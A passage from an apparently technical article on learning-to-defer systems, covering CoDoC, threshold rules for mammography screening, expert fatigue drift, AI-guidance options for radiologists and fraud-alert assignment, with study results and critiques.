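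| Improvement, then a late decline | 93.9 | 94.9 | 94.8 | 94.8 |

Almost all of the gain comes from knowing the expert's usual pattern, and feedback adds at most 0.4 points. The gains were similar when Mou and colleagues replayed the annotators' real answers, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points for the recurrent network, although the last could be due to chance. However, they took the accuracy curves for training from the same sessions they replayed. A hospital would have to predict today's pattern from earlier days, which is harder if the radiologist tires at different times on different days.

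For chest X-rays, they simulated a radiologist using the weekly pattern in a study of 117,402 reports by residents. When they scaled the pattern to the accuracy of real radiologists, the drift was too small to change the deferral decisions over the week. They therefore amplified the swings within each day, by a factor of six for one group of residents and three for another, and describe the result as a stress test. With this stronger drift, time-aware rules raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.792 to about 0.837 for the first group and from 0.774 to about 0.807 for the second. This shows that the method can follow strong drift, but gives little reason to expect it to help with ordinary fatigue.

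They also changed the CIFAR-10 experts' behaviour after training. When accuracy dropped by a further 15 points for five steps, the recurrent network's advantage over the rule that ignores time shrank from 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 points to 2.4, 0.7 and 0.15. In sessions ten steps longer than those in training, the network ranged from 8.2 points better than that rule to 1.6 points worse. The simpler version, which reused its last "defer" output, stayed ahead in every case, so it seems the safer choice for sessions of unpredictable length.

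All of these systems trained the classifier and rejector jointly. The best classifier is the same at every hour, so a time-dependent rejector could also be added to a frozen classifier. Mou and colleagues did not test this.

If a system stops deferring to a tired expert, it can't learn whether the expert has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to check. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies a related problem where experts and their reliability can change, and the system gets results only from the experts it consults. In a test with three groups of CIFAR-10H annotators, each knowledgeable about four classes, the method learned to send images to the more suitable groups.

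### What to refit after a change

A two-stage system can often be updated one part at a time. The table applies to a hospital that either compares separate estimates of the classifier's and the radiologist's errors or trains a rejector directly.

| What changes | What to refit | What can stay | New readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The radiologist | Model of the radiologist's errors, or the rejector | Classifier and its calibration | Needed |
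| The classifier | Calibration, or the rejector | Model of the radiologist's errors | Usually not needed |
| The proportions of familiar cases | Workload threshold, and often calibration | Classifier, if still accurate | Usually not needed |
| The kinds of case, or how images relate to labels | Classifier first, then the deferral rule | Only parts that still do well on new cases | Needed |

When the radiologist changes, a jointly trained classifier may need retraining as well, because its training depended on the previous radiologist's strengths.

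When the classifier changes, the hospital can retrain the rejector with the radiologist's old readings, provided the new classifier did not train on those images. A separate model of the radiologist's errors needs no change unless it takes the old classifier's internal representation as input. In that case, the hospital can keep running the old network to supply that input, or refit the model on the new representation with the old readings.

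A change in the mix of cases is easier to overlook. If group B grows from 300 to 600 of every thousand X-rays and the error rates stay the same, the best rule still defers group B, but the radiologist's workload doubles. Calibration can also fail, even if the classifier is just as accurate on each kind of image. In the earlier example, groups A and C shared a confidence score of 0.85, which matched the classifier's average accuracy on 500 images from A and 200 from C. With 200 from A and 500 from C, only 70 per cent of predictions with that score would be right. The hospital can detect and correct this using recent true labels, without new readings from the radiologist.

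## Adding a deferral rule to systems already in use

A hospital that buys its classifier usually cannot retrain it. The manufacturer may not release the model's parameters, and regulators may approve the software only as a "locked" model that nobody may modify. The hospital still sees the classifier's output for each image, typically a score between 0 and 1. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow), a deferral system that needs only this score from the classifier. The final version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023.

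### How CoDoC decides when to defer

CoDoC learns from past cases, using the classifier's score, the clinician's decision, and the true diagnosis from a biopsy or another later test. It doesn't use the images. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, write that a few hundred past cases are typically enough and that the system runs on a single computer.

On its own, the classifier reports disease whenever the score z reaches a cut-off θ. For each score, CoDoC estimates whether the clinician's answer would be better than the classifier's. It compares them on sensitivity, the share of diseased patients that the system identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients that it clears. The hospital chooses a weight λ between 0 and 1 for sensitivity, and specificity gets a weight of 1 − λ.

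Below the cut-off, the classifier reports no disease, so a clinician changes the outcome only by reporting disease. That corrects a mistake if the patient is ill and creates one if the patient is healthy. Above the cut-off the situation is reversed. Let f(z, m | y) be the density of cases with score z and clinician's decision m among patients whose true diagnosis is y, with 1 for disease and 0 for no disease. The advantage of deferring is then

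$$A(z)=\begin{cases}\lambda\,f(z,1\mid 1)-(1-\lambda)\,f(z,1\mid 0) & \text{if } z<\theta,\\[2pt](1-\lambda)\,f(z,0\mid 0)-\lambda\,f(z,0\mid 1) & \text{if } z\ge\theta.\end{cases}$$

CoDoC defers when the score z falls in its deferral region, the set of scores for which A(z) is positive. Dvijotham and colleagues prove that no other rule based on the score does better.

These invented figures show three score bands from a screening programme with 10,000 women, 100 of whom have cancer. The last two columns give the percentage-point change if a radiologist reads all the mammograms in the band.

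| Score | Women | With cancer | Classifier's answer | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 6,000 | 2 | no cancer | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 400 | 10 | no cancer | +7.0 | −0.4 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 300 | 60 | cancer | −9.0 | +1.8 |

In the middle band, the radiologist finds 7 of the 10 cancers that the classifier would miss and wrongly recalls 40 of the 390 healthy women. With equal weights, CoDoC defers only this band. With λ = 0.1, it also defers the last band, because 0.9 × 1.8 is more than 0.1 × 9.0. Healthy women outnumber women with cancer by 99 to 1, so with equal weights one missed cancer counts as much as 99 false alarms. With λ = 0.1, it still counts as much as 11.

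A sample of past cases contains few diseased patients, so the counts at any one score are noisy. A simpler method, threshold search, tries many pairs of thresholds and keeps the pair that would have worked best on the sample. Several pairs often tie, with no basis in the sample for choosing among them. CoDoC instead spreads each case over nearby scores, a technique called kernel density estimation, which produces a smooth advantage curve that crosses zero at definite points. Dvijotham and colleagues use separate validation cases to choose the amount of smoothing. The two methods gave almost identical results when the sample was large, but CoDoC did better on new patients when the sample contained only 26 cancers.

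CoDoC's score doesn't have to be calibrated, because CoDoC compares how accurate the classifier and the clinician have been at each score. In the running example of a thousand X-rays, suppose the overconfident classifier reports 0.99 for group A, 0.95 for B and 0.85 for C. A rule of this kind would learn that the radiologist is more accurate than the classifier only at 0.95, so it would defer only group B. A plain confidence cut-off that deferred B would also defer C. But CoDoC still makes the same deferral decision for all patients with the same score. If groups B and C shared a score, the rule would defer both, and the system would make 139 errors instead of 129.

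### CoDoC in breast and tuberculosis screening

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC only on historical records. For each deferred case, they looked up what the clinicians had decided at the time.

The largest test used mammograms from the UK, where two readers examine each case and a third may settle disagreements. CoDoC was trained on 12,169 cases, including 243 cancers, and another 48,586 cases were used to choose among versions of it. The test set included 25,856 women, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months.

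| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 62.7 | 92.8 |
| Classifier alone | 64.9 | 93.9 |
| Double reading | 67.6 | 96.1 |
| CoDoC with first reader, tuned for sensitivity | 72.6 | 91.8 |
| CoDoC with first reader, tuned for specificity | 64.4 | 96.5 |
| CoDoC with double reading, tuned for sensitivity | 71.0 | 95.1 |
| CoDoC with double reading, tuned for specificity | 68.3 | 96.9 |

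CoDoC reportedly reduced false positives by 25 per cent compared with double reading while finding as many cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66 per cent, from 2.1 to 0.7 readings per case. The 25 per cent figure is harder to reproduce from the 2022 version of the paper, where specificity rises from 96.1 to 96.9 per cent, which implies about a fifth fewer false positives. The number of women recalled for further tests fell from 48 to 41 per thousand.

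Dvijotham and colleagues also write that CoDoC with a single reader was more accurate than double reading, at 15 per cent of one reader's workload. Whether it was more accurate depends on how much loss of sensitivity one accepts. In the table, its specificity is 0.4 percentage points higher than that of double reading, but its sensitivity is 3.2 points lower, so it detected about 13 fewer of the 414 cancers. The researchers treated losses of less than five points as acceptable in their statistical tests.

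Another test used cases from a US screening centre whose patients were not in the classifier's training data, which is closer to the situation of a hospital that buys its software. The classifier did worse there than in the UK. Its sensitivity was 48.3 per cent and its specificity 86.3 per cent, compared with 50.0 and 88.0 per cent for the centre's radiologists. After learning from 8,783 local cases, CoDoC could match the radiologists' sensitivity and raise specificity to 91.2 per cent, with 55 per cent fewer readings. A hospital can therefore partly adapt a system to its own patients without changing the classifier.

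CoDoC also worked with another developer's classifier at a different US hospital, where it raised specificity from the radiologists' 84.5 per cent to 90.9 per cent and matched their sensitivity of 96.7 per cent. But the test set included only about 30 cancers, so one missed cancer changes the sensitivity by more than three percentage points. According to the paper, the cases CoDoC learned from had also been used to train the classifier. If so, the classifier probably looked more accurate on those cases than it would on new ones.

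For tuberculosis, the data came from 23,954 people who had a chest X-ray at three centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, between 2014 and 2016. Half were used for training and half for testing. The task was to decide who needed Xpert, a laboratory test whose result served as the truth. Five manufacturers' systems had scored every X-ray, and a group of three radiologists had read them with a sensitivity of 89.4 per cent and a specificity of 62.4 per cent. All five systems were better than the radiologists.

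| Manufacturer | Sensitivity, system alone | Sensitivity, CoDoC | Specificity, system alone | Specificity, CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9 | 90.5 | 65.6 | 68.3 |
| 2 | 89.5 | 89.3 | 62.5 | 64.2 |
| 3 | 89.7 | 89.2 | 62.7 | 67.7 |
| 4 | 91.9 | 90.6 | 67.9 | 70.8 |
| 5 | 92.8 | 91.8 | 69.1 | 71.7 |

Dvijotham and colleagues count the first three as improvements, with 5 to 15 per cent fewer false positives. For these, a radiologist had to read roughly one X-ray in three or four. Specificity also rose for manufacturers 4 and 5, but with a larger loss of sensitivity. A hospital could make that trade without a radiologist by raising the system's cut-off.

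To find out whether a better rule could have helped the last two systems, the researchers let CoDoC use up to ten deferral regions and trained it directly on the test set. This isn't a fair test of performance, but it gives an upper limit on what a rule based on the score could achieve. For the two strongest systems, the limit was barely above the performance of the system alone. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before setting up a deferral rule. A poor result would rule out deferral by score, although a rejector with access to the images might still find cases that the radiologist reads better.

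### Two thresholds on a fixed score

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a rule that uses two thresholds on the classifier's score. The classifier clears every mammogram that scores below the lower threshold and flags as suspicious every one above the upper threshold. A radiologist reads those in between. The rule does not model the radiologist. The researchers use the radiologists' record only to choose the thresholds, by checking how accurate the combined system would have been on validation data. Dvijotham and colleagues compare CoDoC to this threshold search.

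The data came from 1,193,197 screening exams at eight German sites. The test set contained 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams from two of these sites, which were not used for training. The table gives percentages for this set, weighted to match the mix of cases in the screening programme.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Exams correctly cleared without a radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
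| One radiologist | 87.2 | 93.4 | – |
| Classifier alone | 84.6 | 91.3 | 91.3 |
| Two thresholds, main setting | 89.8 | 94.3 | 63.0 |
| Two thresholds, fewest readings | 86.8 | 95.9 | 73.8 |
| Two thresholds, highest sensitivity | 93.3 | 91.0 | 44.5 |

The classifier was less accurate than a radiologist overall, but more accurate on exams with very low or very high scores. Dividing the work between them therefore raised both sensitivity and specificity in the main setting. The additional cancers were found on exams scoring above the upper threshold, where the classifier flagged some that the first reader had missed and the second had found.

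Leibig and colleagues used only cancers that screening had detected, so their data could not include cancers that both readers had missed. All the sensitivities are therefore relative to what two radiologists found together. They also assumed in their simulation that radiologists would accept all of the classifier's confident answers, right or wrong.

A prospective trial in Spain has since tested automatic clearing on new patients. Esperanza Elías-Cabot of the Reina Sofía University Hospital in Córdoba and her colleagues published it in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the trial included 31,301 women who had routine mammograms between 2022 and 2024. It compared ordinary double reading with a strategy in which commercial software, Transpara 1.7, classified exams by risk. The strategy treated low-risk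 exams as normal, and two radiologists read each of the others with the software's support.

Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6 per cent. Cancer detections and recalls both rose by about 15 per cent, from 6.3 to 7.3 and from 48 to 55 per thousand women. For each additional cancer found, about six more women without cancer came back for further tests. Both increases occurred with ordinary digital mammography. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image of the breast, both rates stayed about the same while the workload fell by 65.5 per cent.

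The trial provides evidence from real patients that a fixed score can safely remove a large share of the reading. It doesn't show how a learned deferral rule would compare, since its low-risk category doesn't depend on where the radiologists are strong or weak. In routine use, no radiologist would see the cleared exams, so mistakes among them could go unnoticed for a long time. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* quotes the researchers' view that such a system would need automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the software.

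A more cautious approach uses the score to decide whether one radiologist or two read an exam, so every exam still has a human reader. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports on a randomised trial of this kind, in which AI-supported screening found more clinically relevant cancers without a higher rate of false positives.

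### Showing the radiologist the model's answer

A deferral rule can also decide whether a radiologist sees the classifier's answer. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) gives the rejector three options for each case: accept the classifier's answer, ask a radiologist who doesn't see it, or ask a radiologist who does. Seeing the answer improves radiologists' performance on some cases and worsens it on others, so the rejector is meant to show it only where it helps.

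Sun and colleagues' main dataset, Collab-CXR, has 324 chest X-rays that up to ten radiologists had read with and without AI assistance. Each case pairs one image with one of 14 conditions, and the task is to decide whether the image shows that condition. Not every radiologist had read every image, so Sun and colleagues pooled the readings into one unassisted expert and one AI-assisted expert. The classifier and the network that turned each image into 2,048 numbers both stayed fixed.

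They compared four rejectors: two tree-based models (a random forest and XGBoost) and two small neural networks. One network was trained with ordinary cross-entropy to predict whether each option would be correct. The other was trained to minimise the two-stage surrogate loss of Mao and colleagues. The table gives each rejector's best accuracy in per cent, averaged over 20 random splits of the data.

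| Rejector | Without image features | With image features |
|---|---|---|
| Network that predicts correctness | 97.5 | 97.4 |
| Random forest | 97.4 | 96.9 |
| XGBoost | 97.2 | 97.0 |
| Network with the two-stage surrogate | 94.4 | 92.2 |

Sending every case to the assisted radiologists gave 92.3 per cent, the classifier alone 92.0 and the unassisted radiologists 91.9. The simple correctness predictor beat the best of these by 5.2 points and the surrogate loss by 3.1, and sent 38 per cent of cases to a radiologist.

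The correctness predictor reached its best result even when its only input was the name of the condition. It is then a table with 14 entries, such as "leave fractures to the classifier". With so few images, the radiologists' and the classifier's strengths were evidently easier to learn by condition than from the X-rays. The surrogate loss reached only 93.6 per cent with the same input. One likely reason is that accuracy-weighted losses favour similar scores for options that are all right, and all three options were right on most cases. The experiment didn't include an error-weighted loss, so it is weak evidence about surrogate losses in general.

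The researchers simulated the classifier and the assisted radiologist on two larger datasets, CheXpert and VinDr-CXR. A random forest scored highest on CheXpert, with 98.8 per cent compared with 91.0 for the best single option. The correctness predictor scored highest on VinDr-CXR, with 96.9 per cent compared with 94.0.

Without the option of showing guidance, the best rejectors reached 92.0 per cent on Collab-CXR, 95.0 on CheXpert and 95.3 on VinDr-CXR. The gains from adding that option are surprisingly large, because in the simulated data the assisted radiologist's accuracy was between that of the classifier and that of the unassisted radiologist for most conditions, so assistance should rarely have been much better than both. Sun and colleagues suggest that the simpler rejectors overfitted on Collab-CXR. Pooling several radiologists into one expert is a further limitation, because a hospital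 defers to whichever radiologist is on duty, who may be less accurate than the pool.

### Assigning fraud alerts to a team of analysts

A bank that screens account applications for fraud has to divide its cases among many people with limited time. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, build a system for this from three separate parts:

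- A **classifier** estimates the probability of fraud.
- A **model of the analysts** predicts whether a given analyst would decide a given case correctly.
- An **assigner** divides each batch of cases among the analysts and the classifier, within limits that the bank can change every day.

One model covers the whole team and takes the analyst's identity as an input, so it can learn what the analysts have in common from everyone's decisions. It needs only one analyst's decision on each past case, which avoids the extra reviewing that Leitão and colleagues warn about.

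The assigner handles the whole batch at once because the best choice for one case can be bad for the others. Suppose two analysts can each take one more case. Ana would be right on the first case with probability 0.95 and Ben with probability 0.90. On the second case, the probabilities are 0.90 for Ana and 0.60 for Ben. Giving Ana the first case and Ben the second yields an expected 1.55 correct decisions, while swapping the cases yields 1.80. A general-purpose solver searches for the best division, and in the experiments, running it for more than a minute did not noticeably improve the results. This method respects the workload limit in every batch, whereas a threshold meets it only on average. But the bank has to wait for a batch of cases to arrive before assigning them.

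Alves and colleagues tested the system on a public set of a million synthetic bank account applications, of which 1.1 per cent were fraudulent. Nine simulated analysts and the classifier shared the alerts raised by an existing model. Across six combinations of alert rate and error costs, the system reduced the cost of errors by 8.4 per cent on average. In one typical setting, the cost per hundred alerts was 3.40, compared with 3.63 for a method with a separate model of each analyst, 4.0 for random assignment and 4.58 for the classifier alone.

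The system did significantly better than the method with separate models in five of the six settings. In the sixth, where false alarms carried a very small penalty, it was no better than random assignment because the model could not predict which analysts would be right. The simulated analysts' errors depended on the details of each application, which is more realistic than an expert who is perfect on some classes and guesses on the rest. But the researchers designed each analyst to do better than rejecting every flagged application, so the test included no very poor decision-makers.

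Companies that use a large language model through a paid service have much the same problem as a hospital with locked software. A score-based rule like CoDoC is harder for them to apply, because a written answer doesn't necessarily come with a single number to threshold. Training a rejector on recorded mistakes requires only a record of which answers were right, as in Clivio and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o. For tasks where an answer can be partly correct, a company could use the more general loss from *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*.

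### Whether people do as well on the cases they receive

All of these rules assume that people will be as accurate on deferred cases as they were on similar cases in the past. This assumption fails if their accuracy on the same kind of case changes. In the running example, if the radiologist's error rate on group B rose from 8 to 14 per cent, the system would make 147 errors instead of 129. A new mix of cases doesn't break the assumption by itself. The radiologist errs on 16.4 per cent of all images but only 8 per cent of group B, and the rule already uses the lower figure for group B.

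Readers who know that software has already removed the normal exams may look harder for disease, or recall more patients to be safe. A day without easy cases may also be more tiring, which would add to the expert drift that Mou and colleagues study.

Retrospective tests can't detect such changes. Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on UK readers whose decisions it had not learned from, and it improved every reader's sensitivity or specificity. But those readers had made their decisions during ordinary screening, which included all the easy cases. The result suggests that a rule can carry over from one group of readers to another, but it doesn't show what happens when the rule selects which cases they read.

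The Spanish trial is better evidence, and it suggests that radiologists do read differently. Clearing exams automatically cannot find additional cancers, so unless the compared groups of exams differed, radiologists must have found more cancers in the exams that remained. The mix of those exams was also unusual, with radiologists finding about 20 cancers per thousand exams they read, compared with 6.3 under ordinary double reading. They also recalled more women, although the share of recalled women who had cancer stayed at about 13 per cent. The radiologists also had support from the software, so the trial doesn't separate the effect of that support from that of the new mix.

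People may also respond differently to a case because software selected it. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial with nearly 55,000 women, AI software and radiologists flagged suspicious mammograms, and a consensus discussion decided whom to recall. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues found in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* that recalled women were more likely to have cancer if the software had flagged their mammogram than if a radiologist had. One explanation is that radiologists in the discussion demanded stronger evidence before acting on the software's flags. The researchers lean toward this explanation. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* quotes them as saying that the results suggest "a differential reliance on decision support", which may reduce the benefit of the software. But the software's flags could also have been more accurate to begin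 with, and the share of recalled women with cancer can't show which explanation is right.

The system's design can limit these effects. Leibig and colleagues would not show radiologists the classifier's opinion on referred exams, to avoid biasing them. Their rule also removes the most suspicious exams along with the clearly normal ones, and they describe the share of cancers among the referred exams as similar to that in the whole population. This keeps the radiologist's task closer to the one in the historical records, although it no longer includes the obvious cases.

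Alves and colleagues also point out that a system may give the hardest cases to the best analyst, whose error rate then looks worse than a weaker colleague's. They recommend regularly giving each analyst some randomly chosen cases, both to evaluate analysts fairly and to keep the model of the analysts up to date. A hospital could do the same, which would also give it readings of cases that the rule normally doesn't send to the radiologist. This adds few errors if the share of random cases is small. In the running example, sending a random 25 of the 500 images in group A to the radiologist would add about one error per thousand X-rays.
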